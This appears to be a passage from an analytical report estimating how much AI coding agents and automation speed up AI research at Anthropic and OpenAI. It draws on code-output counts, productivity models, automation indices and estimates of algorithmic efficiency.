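A doubling is also an imperfect sign that a self-sustaining loop has started. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index adds 9% to research productivity, and calculate that a self-sustaining loop needs 15%. At 9%, productivity would double after eight points without the loop sustaining itself. If the gain per point soon rose above 15%, acceleration could become self-sustaining well before the pace had doubled. Tracking how much each new model adds to productivity would therefore give earlier warning than waiting for a doubling, provided that Anthropic asked comparable staff the same question each time.

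## Inferring researcher uplift from Anthropic's eightfold code output

Anthropic's conclusion that AI had not doubled its pace of progress depended on what staff said and on one officer's judgement, neither of which outsiders can check. In June 2026 the company reported, from a count of merged code, that its engineers were merging about eight times as much per day as in 2021–2024. In July, Kwa used that figure, rather than self-reports, to estimate that coding agents alone gave Anthropic a researcher uplift of about 2.5. His estimate depends little on which economic model he uses but heavily on how much a line of code is now worth.

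### What Anthropic counted

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* measures lines of code merged (accepted into the company's shared codebase) per engineer per day. This rate was constant from 2021 to 2024, began to climb in 2025, when Claude could run code as well as suggest it, and climbed faster in 2026. According to Kwa, it was 2.5 times its 2021–2024 level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second.

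Anthropic describes the baseline in three ways: 2021–2025, 2021–2024 and 2024 alone. The last two are equivalent if output was flat over those years. Including 2025 would raise the average, so eight times that average would mean an even larger rise since 2024. Anthropic also attributes the gain to "the typical engineer", but the figure is a mean, which a few prolific people can raise. It is total lines divided by the number of active contributors, defined as anyone who wrote a merged change in the previous twelve months.

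By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of merged lines of code, up from a low single-digit percentage before Claude Code appeared in February 2025. Anthropic's leaders had given a figure of 90% or more, which included scripts and experimental code that never reach the shared codebase. In October 2025, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* examined an earlier version of the claim and concluded that AI wrote about 90% of merged lines on a minority of teams and closer to 50% across the company.

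The share of code that AI writes does not measure uplift, because an engineer who spends as long instructing Claude and checking its work as they would have spent writing the code themselves has saved no time, even if Claude wrote every line. The rise in output is better evidence, though it covers only merged code and so misses many of the throwaway scripts that researchers write for experiments. Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain" because it measures quantity and not quality.

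### From lines of code to research output

Kwa treats a researcher's output as the product of two ingredients, code and everything else (thinking, writing, running experiments, talking to colleagues). The simplest formula economists use for combining ingredients is the Cobb–Douglas function,

Y = q_n^β × q_o^(1−β),

where Y is the value of the research, q_n the amount of code and q_o the amount of other work, both relative to their level before AI. The exponent β is the share of time that researchers spent on coding before AI, which Kwa sets at one half. He assumes that AI helps with nothing except code, so q_o stays at 1. If M is the factor by which code output has risen, researcher uplift is

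U = M^β = 8^0.5 = 2.83.

Uplift is much smaller than 8 because each additional piece of code adds less when the amount of thinking and planning stays the same. In this version, researchers still spend half their time coding, so the whole increase in code output comes from coding faster. METR's example of value uplift uses the same arithmetic.

Two of Kwa's choices lower the estimate. If AI also made non-coding work 1.3 times faster, the uplift would be 3.22. And Anthropic published its figure before the second quarter ended, so if output kept growing exponentially, it would have passed ten times the baseline by the end of June.

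### Why substitution hardly matters

The Cobb–Douglas function builds in one particular assumption about how easily researchers can replace other work with code. To vary it, Kwa uses the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) function,

Y = [β q_n^ρ + (1−β) q_o^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ−1)/σ.

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between the two ingredients. At σ = 0, extra code is useless without matching extra work of the other kind, which is the case Amdahl's law describes. At σ = 1 the function becomes Cobb–Douglas, and at high values one ingredient can easily replace the other.

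Anthropic did not publish g, the factor by which AI speeds up an hour of coding. But if researchers divide their time so as to get the most research done, g is tied to the two other quantities:

U = [β g^(σ−1) + (1−β)]^(1/(σ−1)) and M = g^σ / U^(σ−1).

With M = 8 and a chosen σ, these two equations determine g and U. If σ = 0.5, the second equation simplifies to M = √(g × U), and the solution is a coding speedup of g = 23.3 and an uplift of U = 2.75, which gives √(23.3 × 2.75) ≈ 8. Kwa's results for other values, all with β = 0.5, are below.

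| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Researcher uplift | Share of time now spent coding | Coding speedup needed for 8× code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.56 | 3.5% | 114 |
| 0.5 | 2.75 | 17% | 23.3 |
| 0.7 | 2.80 | 32% | 12.5 |
| 1 | 2.83 | 50% | 8.0 |
| 2 | 2.91 | 83% | 4.8 |
| 3 | 3.07 | 95% | 4.2 |

Two effects offset each other. When code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers who can code faster move their time elsewhere. Code output can then rise eightfold only with an enormous speedup, which frees a lot of time for other work. When code is a good substitute, researchers spend more of their time on it, and a modest speedup is enough to explain the increase.

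The near-perfect cancellation is partly luck. Close to σ = 1, the sensitivity of ln U to σ is β(1−β)[(ln M)²/2 − ln M], which is zero when M is e², or about 7.4, and M happens to be 8. The cancellation is weaker at a lower M. If code output had risen only 2.5-fold, moving σ from 0.5 to 2 would lower the uplift from 1.72 to 1.45. That range is still narrow compared with the other uncertainties, which supports Kwa's view that code output is a better starting point than an estimate of coding speed. Uplift inferred from coding speed depends more on σ. For example, a 12.5-fold coding speedup implies an uplift of 2.8 if σ is 0.7, but 6.75 if σ is 2.

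The eightfold increase also rules out strict complements (σ = 0). In that case, even instant coding would free only the half of the week that researchers used to spend on code. Other work could then at most double, and so could code, which has to rise in proportion to it. For code to rise eightfold, coding would need to have taken up at least seven eighths of the week before AI. A commenter on a copy of Kwa's note pointed out that this limit more or less assumes nobody writes wasted code.

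Kwa thinks σ is at least 0.5, because a lower value would require coding to be more than 23 times faster and to take less than 17% of people's time. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) estimates that the largest time saving for any METR staff member was about 13-fold. If that is also the limit for Anthropic's staff, σ is at least about 0.7, though the transcripts date from January and Anthropic has had stronger models since.

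### Low-stakes and high-stakes code

AI probably speeds up writing a plotting script more than writing the code for a large training run, and a line of the plotting script is also worth less. Kwa therefore tries a second version of the model with two kinds of code. In this version, the speedup on high-stakes code is the cube root of the speedup on low-stakes code. The two kinds are complements, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, and code as a whole still combines with other work through a Cobb–Douglas function.

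Suppose researchers used to divide their coding time evenly between the two kinds. For total lines to rise eightfold, AI has to make low-stakes code 22.6 times faster and high-stakes code 2.8 times faster. Researchers then need only about a quarter of their coding time for low-stakes code. They write 11.8 times as much of it as before and 4.2 times as much high-stakes code, which averages out at eight times as many lines. But the value of the code rises less than eightfold, because the scarcer kind holds it back:

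1 / (0.5/11.8 + 0.5/4.2) = 6.2.

The uplift is the square root of 6.2, or 2.49.

Kwa gets 2.33 if low-stakes code used to take 90% of coding time and 2.66 if it took 30%. He considers shares outside that range implausible, since a share below 30% would require low-stakes code to be more than 45 times faster. His figures for uneven splits contain a mistake. His formula for how researchers divide their time weights the two kinds of code differently from his formula for the code's value, and the weights agree only when the split is even. As low-stakes code nears 100% of the total, his estimate approaches about 2.3, but the limit should be 2.83, his result for a single kind of code. Consistent weights give a range of 2.40 to 2.76, with the lowest value at the 30% share, so the correction is small and every estimate stays above 2. Kwa notes that Claude checked his mathematics but no other person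 did.

### Whether a line is worth what it used to be

All of these estimates treat a line merged in 2026 as equal to a line of the same kind merged in 2023. Kwa gives three plausible reasons this may be wrong.

One is verbosity, since AI may use more lines to do the same thing. Kwa compared the code that ten developers in METR's first trial submitted with and without AI. With AI they wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines per task (a 95% interval), and his central estimate, which he calls sketchy, is 1.83. If that holds at Anthropic, code output adjusted for verbosity has risen 8/1.83 = 4.4-fold, and his version with two kinds of code gives an uplift of 1.84 to 2.08 (1.92 to 2.07 with consistent weights). The verbosity of tools from early 2025 would therefore be enough on its own to lower the estimate to about 2.

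Kwa doubts that verbosity explains much of the recent growth. He thinks AI was already writing most of Anthropic's code when output was 2.5 times the baseline, and that newer models are not much wordier. His argument holds even with Redwood Research's lower estimate of AI's share. If AI uses 1.83 times as many lines as humans for the same functionality, and its share of merged lines rose from 50% to 80%, this would inflate the count by about 21%, but the count rose 3.2-fold between the last quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026.

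Barely useful code is a harder problem. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool that draws the dependencies between a project's tasks, and a complete reworking of a project's statistics for one sanity check. The CES function partly accounts for such code, because extra code adds less and less value when σ is low, but it doesn't account for people writing code beyond the point where it repays their time. Kwa suggests a floor for the value of this code. If people get less than a 25-fold speedup on it and still choose to write it, it must be worth at least 4% as much as the code they would otherwise have written by hand. That floor is low enough that the code could still be worth very little.

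Not all of the extra work is trivial, though. In April 2026, Claude produced more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's programming interface a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that the fixes would have taken a person four years. Nobody had thought them worth that much of an engineer's time, but they clearly had some value.

The remaining possibility is that staff spend more time on coding than is good for the research, because it has become more fun or because they overestimate how much AI helps, as the developers in METR's first trial did. This matters more than it may appear, because the stable results in the table depend on people moving their time to wherever it is most useful. Suppose σ is 0.5 and researchers still spend half their time coding, when 17% would be best. Then coding is only eight times faster, not 23, and the eightfold increase in code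 raises research output by

1 / (0.5/8 + 0.5) = 1.78,

where Kwa's table has 2.75. Anthropic could test for this by measuring how much time its researchers now spend on code.

Changes in who contributes could also distort the count. The average would fall if salespeople began to write a little code and rise if occasional contributors stopped. Kwa thinks neither effect is large. Uneven gains are another reason to lower the estimate. If half the staff wrote 14 times as much code as before and the other half twice as much, the average increase would still be eightfold, but the average uplift would be (√14 + √2)/2 = 2.58, not 2.83. If the 14-fold half were product engineers, the researchers' uplift would be only 1.41.

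Kwa presents the conclusion as his own opinion and says that others at METR disagree. One of them, Nate Rush, who co-authored METR's first trial, finds a doubling of individual researchers' output plausible but thinks Kwa infers too much from a single measure. Rush suggests that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy, and about half of what remains has very little value, the real increase in code is nearer 2.5-fold. Under Cobb–Douglas, that increase implies an uplift of 1.58.

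### The share of time spent on coding

Kwa set β to one half because that is about the median of what people tell him is reasonable. He keeps it fixed, although he is very unsure of it and says a fuller analysis should vary it. The table varies β in the Cobb–Douglas formula for the reported increase in code, the increase after Kwa's correction for verbosity, and Rush's figure.

| Share of time spent coding before AI | Code output 8× | 4.4× (less verbosity) | 2.5× (Rush) |
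|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.52 | 1.34 | 1.20 |
| 30% | 1.87 | 1.56 | 1.32 |
| 40% | 2.30 | 1.80 | 1.44 |
| 50% | 2.83 | 2.09 | 1.58 |
| 60% | 3.48 | 2.42 | 1.73 |
| Share at which uplift reaches 2 | 33% | 47% | 76% |

The uplift estimate depends far more on the share of time researchers spent coding before AI than on the elasticity. If the eightfold figure is taken at face value, uplift exceeds 2 only if coding used to fill more than a third of the week. Correcting the figure for verbosity raises that threshold to almost half. The relevant share is that of the people whose work moves research forward, and senior researchers who mostly choose and interpret experiments may already have spent much less than half their time on code.

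Kwa concludes that uplift is probably over 2, with 2.5 as a reasonable central estimate. By Greenblatt's rule, an uplift of 2.5 would mean a progress multiplier of about 1.66. To get 2.5, the coding share must be about 44% with the full eightfold increase in code output, or about 62% with the corrected increase.

### How more code turned into finished work elsewhere

Anthropic does not publish what its extra code achieved, but two large studies of other developers measured both the code they wrote and what came of it. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) identified when more than 100,000 developers on GitHub adopted each of three generations of AI tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone. They matched each adopter with a developer who had been similarly active a year earlier, because a comparison group from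 the same year might have been using AI privately. As a check, they ran the same analysis on two tools without AI. One had no lasting effect on activity and the other raised it by about 23%, compared with 109% for agents that work alongside the developer.

The effect of AI shrank at each step towards a finished product. With all three generations of tools combined, developers wrote 17.3 times as many lines of code, made 2.8 times as many commits (saved sets of related changes) and opened 2.5 times as many pull requests (proposals to merge a change). But they worked on only 1.5 times as many projects and published 1.3 times as many releases. With agents that work alongside the developer, lines of code rose about eightfold, as at Anthropic, but releases rose by 20%.

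Verbosity could explain part of the gap between lines and commits. Demirer and colleagues argue that it cannot explain why the gains keep shrinking at later stages, since the number of pull requests or releases doesn't depend on how wordy the code is. They attribute the pattern to the human work needed at each stage, such as reviewing and integrating changes, and estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between that work and the previous stage's output. In their fitted model, unlimited code would raise releases by only about 9% if AI helped only with writing it.

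An elasticity of 0.25 is half of Kwa's lower bound. With that value, his equations imply that producing eight times as much code would require coding to be about 270 times faster and to take 1.5% of researchers' time. If researchers instead kept coding for half the week, eight times as much code would multiply their output by only 1.26. The two elasticities are different quantities, because Demirer and colleagues hold human effort at the later stages fixed, while Kwa lets researchers shift their time to the bottleneck. People do shift their time, but not instantly or perfectly, so Anthropic's situation probably lies between these two assumptions.

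Research also differs from software products in ways that favour Anthropic. A script that answers one research question is useful even if it is never released. Releases also lag behind code. The least active developers gained most, so the averages may be a poor guide to full-time engineers. Most of the adopters were also using models from 2025. But the study also found a parallel to barely useful code in new iPhone apps. Their number rose from 30,000–50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026, while total use of new apps in their first three months did not grow. The share with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86%. Either many of the extra apps were poor or users had not found them yet.

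The other study is a closer match because it followed a single company. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examined a software firm whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their merged pull requests within a year by using AI. The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests over 28 months. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, which is 2.09 times as many.

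Not all of that rise was due to AI. He and colleagues compared each developer's output with their own earlier output and with that of coworkers in the same month, and estimate that AI multiplied output by 1.46. Output rose about 12% when developers started using AI, and the rest of the gain built up as they used it more. The tools were not randomly assigned, and the estimated average effect of adoption ranges from 14% to 42% depending on the statistical method. He and colleagues regard their results as an upper bound for the industry, because the firm set no limit on AI spending, was keen on the tools and had many new codebases. The gain was 44% in code repositories created since 2022, and a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones.

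The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, even though a target gives people a reason to split their work into smaller pieces. The firm's total number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers rose by half, so the load per reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a reviewer fell from 39% to 21%, as automated review took over more of the work. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is some reassurance about quality, though this measure would miss damage that takes longer to appear. Anthropic reports the same bottleneck in human review, and an automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change there.

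Both studies suggest that the pull request is a better unit than the line of code, and Anthropic has used it too. *Understand Claude Code’s impact with contribution metrics* calls merged pull requests a close proxy for what Anthropic's engineering teams care about, and repeats the company's figure of a 67% rise in them per engineer per day. Under Kwa's formula, that rise gives an uplift of 1.29, while the 2.5-fold rise in lines in late 2025 gives 1.58.

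The two outside studies give a rough way to convert the later figure from lines of code to pull requests. On a logarithmic scale, pull requests rose about 0.32 times as much as lines in the GitHub study and about 0.70 times as much at the software firm. At those rates, eight times as many lines would come with 1.9 to 4.3 times as many pull requests. If researchers spend half their time coding, the uplift would be 1.4 to 2.1. This conversion probably undercounts, because pull requests have grown partly by containing more real work, and it leaves out any help AI gives with work other than coding. Kwa's 2.5 is above this range.

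## Counts of research work done by AI at Anthropic and OpenAI

Lines of code and pull requests cover only the coding part of research. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each published figures meant to cover the rest as well. Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. OpenAI reported that its agents put in 3.1 workdays for every workday of its research staff, and that it now had an "automated research intern". These figures measure how much work AI does, not how much faster the work goes. Even if AI took over 26% of a fixed workload completely, staff would finish that workload only 1.35 times as fast.

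### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

According to the data-visualisation site Globaia, Anthropic sorted its model development into 378 kinds of task, such as designing experiments and repairing failed training runs. Every month it rated how much of the work Claude did, on a scale that Epoch AI developed. The scale runs from AL0, where people work without AI, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. At AL3 ("collaborates"), AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4 ("leads"), it does most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises.

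Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that in August more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. That share includes the 26% that Claude led, so at least 64% was at AL3. A year earlier, most of the work was at a lower level, where AI only assists.

The share at AL4 was 1% in March, then 3%, 12%, 14%, 22%, and 26% in August. Some of this steep rise may come from how Anthropic counts. A task adds nothing to the share until it reaches AL4, and then it counts in full. If many kinds of task were just below AL4, a modest improvement in Claude could have moved a lot of them up to it at once.

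Claude rated the tasks using Slack messages and other internal records. Anthropic checked these ratings against staff ratings, and the two agreed exactly 59% of the time and to within one level 97% of the time. Two staff members rating the same task agreed exactly only 35% of the time, so Claude seems to be at least as consistent a rater as a person. But even small errors in one direction could change Claude's share substantially, because so much of the work is rated AL3, one level below the cutoff. Claude's share would be 32% if a tenth of the AL3 work really belonged at AL4, and about 20% if a quarter of the AL4 work belonged at AL3.

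Staff ratings are also an imperfect check, since the developers in METR's first trial misjudged how much AI was helping them. Anthropic calls the index a prototype and wants outside verification and shared definitions across companies. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Anthropic plans to have independent evaluators monitor its key metrics.

### OpenAI's automated research intern

In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI announced that it had reached the goal it set in autumn 2025 of building an AI research intern. It defines this as a system that people direct and that can complete clearly specified pieces of research, some of which would take an experienced person several days. The definition doesn't state how often the system must succeed or how much direction it may need, so it is hard to tell when a system meets it.

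The most relevant evidence comes from tasks that OpenAI's researchers gave to coding agents. An AI classifier judged whether the agents had succeeded, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long a person would have needed. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But over six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks in the 4–8 hour group. These interventions affect how much time the agents save, but they don't contradict the claim, since the definition allows for human direction. The analysis also left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, and agents may do worst on those.

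Suppose a task takes six hours by hand. A researcher spends half an hour describing it to an agent and another half hour checking and correcting the result. If the agent succeeds 60% of the time and the researcher does the task by hand otherwise, the average human time is 1 + 0.4 × 6 = 3.4 hours. The task speedup is only about 1.8 (6 / 3.4), even though the agent can do a six-hour task.

Most of OpenAI's other measurements are of activity. Total agent runtime in the research organisation was below total human working time before June, and reached 3.1 times human working time by mid-August. The number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since tracking began in January 2025, though OpenAI notes that its computing power had also grown significantly. One measurement is closer to human time saved. Researchers now post less often in a main internal channel for technical help,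 and one team has stopped holding office hours for troubleshooting. As far as OpenAI knows, the questions have not moved to another channel run by people.

OpenAI does not convert any of these numbers into a speedup. It expects the overall pace of research to grow more slowly than they do, because the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' effort.

### From a share of work to a limit on speedup

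If AI does a fraction a of a fixed workload and people spend no time on that part, people finish the whole workload 1/(1 − a) times as fast. This is Amdahl's law with an infinite speedup on the automated part. With a = 0.26, the limit on the speedup is 1/0.74 = 1.35, and raising that to Greenblatt's labour exponent of 0.55 gives a progress multiplier of 1.18. For March, when Claude led 1% of the work, the limit on the speedup is 1.01, so a 26-fold rise in the share raises the limit by about a third.

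Even this estimate overstates the speedup for work at AL4, because a person has to write the request, supervise the work and approve the result. If that takes a fifth of the time the task used to take, the speedup falls to 1/(0.74 + 0.26 × 0.2) = 1.26. If it takes half, the speedup is 1.15.

However, 1.35 is the limit only for the speedup from the 26%. Claude also helps with the 64% of the work at AL3, and the rating doesn't show how much time that saves. The table gives the uplift for several possible time savings on that work, assuming AI saves no time on the remaining 10%.

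| Human time still needed for work Claude leads | AL3 work takes as long as before | AL3 work takes 80% as long | AL3 work takes half as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.35 | 1.63 | 2.38 |
| A fifth | 1.26 | 1.51 | 2.12 |
| Half | 1.15 | 1.35 | 1.82 |

Halving the time that people spend on AL3 work would speed up research far more than removing all supervision from AL4 work. Consistent with this, Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff told METR during its autumn study that research was advancing mainly with AI's assistance, not through fully autonomous contributions. The headline share may therefore reflect the smaller part of the gain.

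The formula also assumes that the workload stays the same. Output can rise above the limit if agents do extra work that nobody would have done by hand. Suppose agents fully automate the 26% and also run additional experiments that take no human time and are worth a fifth of the old weekly output. Weekly output is then 1.35 + 0.2 = 1.55 times what it was. A commenter on Redwood Research's blog called the fraction of work done by AI a relatively useless measure because having AI changes what work a company does.

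AI's share of the work can also look more impressive than it is when AI adds new work. In an earlier post, Redwood Research guessed that if AI wrote 90% of the code, engineers would become less than twice as productive, although the formula would allow a tenfold gain. It gave the reason that AI lets people easily generate a lot of code with very little value.

### How the unit changes the share

In METR's example, an academic uses AI to make a website in 4 hours. Making it by hand would have taken 120 hours, but the website is worth less than 20 hours of ordinary work. AI therefore speeds up the work 30 times if we count the hours the website would have taken by hand, but less than 5 times if we count what the website is worth.

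| Unit | Share of the week's work done with AI |
|---|---|
| Work the academic would have done before AI | 0% |
| Hours the academic now spends | 10% |
| Value of the work | 10–36% |
| Hours the work would have taken by hand | 77% |
| Text and code generated by AI | 100% |

Putting the 77% into the formula gives a speedup limit of 4.3, although the value of the academic's work rose at most 1.4-fold. The formula limits the speedup on the old workload only if the percentage is a share of the time that workload used to take.

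Counting kinds of task raises a similar problem. If all 378 kinds counted equally, 26% would be about 98 of them, and a daily task would count as much as one that comes up twice a year. Splitting coding into finer categories would then raise Claude's share without any change in the work. Epoch AI rated a list of only 62 tasks by its own best guess. It judged that AI already leads in writing code, generating training data and launching runs, while people still choose what to work on, allocate compute and decide what to release.

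OpenAI sorted its agents' output by Epoch AI's categories, measured in tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes), and found that high-level planning was a minimal fraction of the total. This is weak evidence about who does the planning, because a decision to drop a project can take one sentence, while the code for a single experiment may run to thousands of lines. Owen's interviews suggest that planning also takes up a small share of human researchers' hours.

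The 3.1 agent-workdays are the easiest figure to misread. Agents account for 3.1 of every 4.1 workdays, or 76%, which the formula would turn into a fourfold speedup. But the number of agent-workdays would also double if agents took twice as long over the same tasks, or if researchers gave each task to two agents and kept the better result. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* interprets the figure as the amount of work OpenAI hands to agents, not the number of researchers they could replace.

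### Spending on inference

Agents' use of chips for inference, which means running a trained model, can also serve as an indicator. By mid-August, the median member of OpenAI's research organisation, ranked by agent use, was using more than $600 of inference a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the member at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, those rates come to more than $150,000 and $1.75 million.

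These sums carry some information that ratings lack, because the company gives up other uses of its chips to provide the inference. OpenAI reassigns freed chips quickly. After it restricted work on its Astra model in August for security reasons, the chips allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59% in a week, and other models took up about 85% of the difference. So when a company lets its researchers run thousands of dollars' worth of agents a day, it presumably expects to gain more from them than from other uses of the chips.

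That expectation may be wrong, and OpenAI's own cost is probably lower than the customer price. Spending also grows when agents use more tokens to get the same result. Inference's share of the research budget would be more useful to know, and Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish it alongside the shares for staff, data and experiments. Under the assumptions that link the labour exponent to salaries' share of spending, inference's share would show how much progress depends on inference.

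Counts of AI's work also leave out the compute used for inference. The progress multiplier holds total compute equal, so chips that run agents are not available for experiments. If a company moved 10% of its experimental compute to agents, Greenblatt's rule gives 0.9^0.45 = 0.95, a 5% loss in the pace of progress. Researcher uplift would have to reach about 1.09 to make up for it. Cunningham and colleagues treat inference as a separate input to research, and warn that slow growth in inference compute could limit the gains from better models if those models need much more of it to be useful.

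### Whether the counts show an acceleration

Even if all of these counts are accurate, there is still reason to doubt that research has sped up, because faster research should make the models improve faster. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that someone looking only at the released models could validly have argued that progress jumped once, at Mythos Preview, and that its rate did not otherwise change. The same doubt applies to OpenAI's data, since its researchers also had more chips when they ran more experiments.

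Released models are a late indicator, though. Claude led only 3% of Anthropic's work in April, so the AI work behind the rise in the index contributed little to the models released in spring and early summer. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR's autumn study also covered three unreleased models, whose training runs finished between July and October. METR estimated that Anthropic's recent pace on well-specified tasks was about twice its earlier pace, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI, with substantial uncertainty.

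The AI Futures Project calculated that AI alone would then be speeding up progress about 1.7 times, according to Globaia. Under Greenblatt's rule, that requires an uplift of about 2.6 if the figure refers to software progress, or 3.7 if it refers to overall progress. Claude's 26% is not enough to produce this uplift. If supervising AL4 work takes a fifth of the time the work used to take, people would also have to finish the AL3 work about 2.8 to 5.4 times as fast as before. That is possible, but the index doesn't show it. Otherwise, new kinds of work must be adding a lot, labour must matter more than Greenblatt thinks, or METR's estimate must be too high.

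METR's estimate could be too high because it rests on tasks whose results are easy to check. But METR also compared Anthropic's public risk report from August with private data and concluded that the report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, responded that AI was speeding up the company's research but that it was "hard to say exactly how much". ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement, in which he also promised Anthropic's own analysis within weeks.

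## Looking for a break in algorithmic-efficiency and capability trends

If AI is speeding up research, models should eventually improve faster, or need less compute to reach the same level. Outsiders can look for such a change in public data without asking researchers how productive they feel. The one clear candidate so far came around April 2024, when frontier models began to improve almost twice as fast as before. That was ten months before Claude Code appeared, when AI gave researchers little help, so AI assistance can explain only a small part of the change. A multiplier of the size that surveys suggest would be much harder to see, because published estimates of how fast algorithms improve range from about 1.5-fold to 20-fold a year.

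### Estimating algorithmic efficiency

The simplest way to estimate algorithmic efficiency is to choose a benchmark score, list the models that reached it, and plot their training compute against their release dates. If one model reached the score with 10^25 operations and another did so two years later with 10^24, efficiency rose tenfold, or about 3.2-fold a year.

Few models have nearly the same score and known training compute, so one odd pair can distort the result. Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI, gives an extreme case. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well, and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. Taken literally, the pair implies efficiency was growing 5^12-fold a year, or about 240 million-fold.

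Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, avoided relying on a few matched pairs by putting all models on one scale. They assumed that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's capability C and the benchmark's difficulty D:

score = σ(α × (C − D)),

where σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100% and α sets how steeply scores rise on that benchmark. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The oldest and newest models rarely took the same tests, but models in between took some of both, which links them. The fit used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses the same method with different units.

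A second equation separates the effect of compute from that of algorithms:

C = k × log F + b,

where F is training compute, k is how much extra compute helps, and b is the quality of the algorithms. To estimate k, Ho and colleagues needed models built in the same way with different amounts of compute. They had enough data on only three families, all versions of Meta's Llama, and the average k was 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. A year of better algorithms was therefore worth as much as multiplying compute by exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

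Frontier capability rose about 0.55 a year in total, so compute must account for the remaining 0.25. That would take compute growth of about 4.5-fold a year, which is consistent with the four- to fivefold estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. On these numbers, algorithms supplied a little over half of the progress, somewhat less than the two thirds that Greenblatt assumes.

However, the sixfold figure depends heavily on k, because if extra compute helps a model less, better algorithms must explain more of the improvement. Using only the Llama 2 models gives fourfold growth, and using only Llama 3.1 gives twentyfold. Ho and colleagues do not know why Llama 3.1 differs. Their full range is 1-fold (no progress) to 50-fold.

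Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, applied the same idea to METR's time horizons. Horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, so their natural logarithm grew by about 1.19 a year. The paper estimates that raising the logarithm of training compute by 1 raises the logarithm of the horizon by about 0.454. To explain the trend, compute and algorithms together must therefore have contributed 1.19/0.454 = 2.62 a year. If training compute grew fourfold a year, it contributed 1.39 and algorithms contributed the other 1.23, equivalent to a 3.4-fold efficiency gain each year. The paper's own estimate is 3.5, with an interval from 2 to 37. The interval is wide because the result is sensitive to the 0.454 estimate. Using 0.35 instead would give 7.4, and using 0.55 would give 2.2.

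### Why the estimates disagree

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated that algorithmic efficiency grew threefold a year, the figure forecasters have used most. Their estimate covers only pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Because the data end in 2023, it is now best read as a historical estimate. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, ran experiments instead of comparing released models and found slower growth. Aaron Scher (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, fitted trend lines through models that had reached the same capability level and found much faster growth. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho compared most of these estimates and guessed that the rate was tenfold a year.

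| Estimate | Growth in efficiency per year | Range given | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, small training runs | 1.5× | none | Pre-training |
| Gundlach and colleagues, frontier-sized runs | 2.1–2.5× | none | Pre-training |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | 3× | 1.5–64× | Pre-training |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5× | 2–37× | Mostly pre-training, judged by time horizon |
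| Ho and colleagues | 6× | 1–50× | Mostly pre-training, judged by 38 benchmarks |
| Anson Ho's guess | 10× | 2–50× | All training |
| Scher | 16–20× | 2–200× | Mostly pre-training, catching up with earlier models |

Part of the disagreement is about what to count. The threefold estimate leaves out post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant or a reasoning model. Companies have put much of their recent effort into that stage, so Anson Ho's figure for all training should be higher, but he cannot measure the difference because companies publish very little about post-training compute.

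Scher's 16 is the median of his lines, and his overall guess is 20. These figures describe the catch-up rate, which is how quickly the compute needed to repeat a known result falls. Repeating a result can be much easier than getting it first, because a developer can train a small model on the output of a large one, a method called distillation. DistilBERT kept 97% of the abilities of the model it copied and took 3% of the compute. The small model's total leaves out the compute that went into the large model, so the efficiency gain looks enormous. A company at the frontier has no larger model to copy, so the catch-up rate is probably too high for the progress multiplier, which concerns how fast the leading company moves.

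The statistical methods also cannot easily separate the effect of good algorithms from that of large budgets, because the companies with the most compute tend to have the best researchers. The threefold estimate assumes that all developers had equally good methods at any given date, and Parker Whitfill has argued that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower if they did not. Anson Ho, the estimate's first author, calls the criticism potentially devastating.

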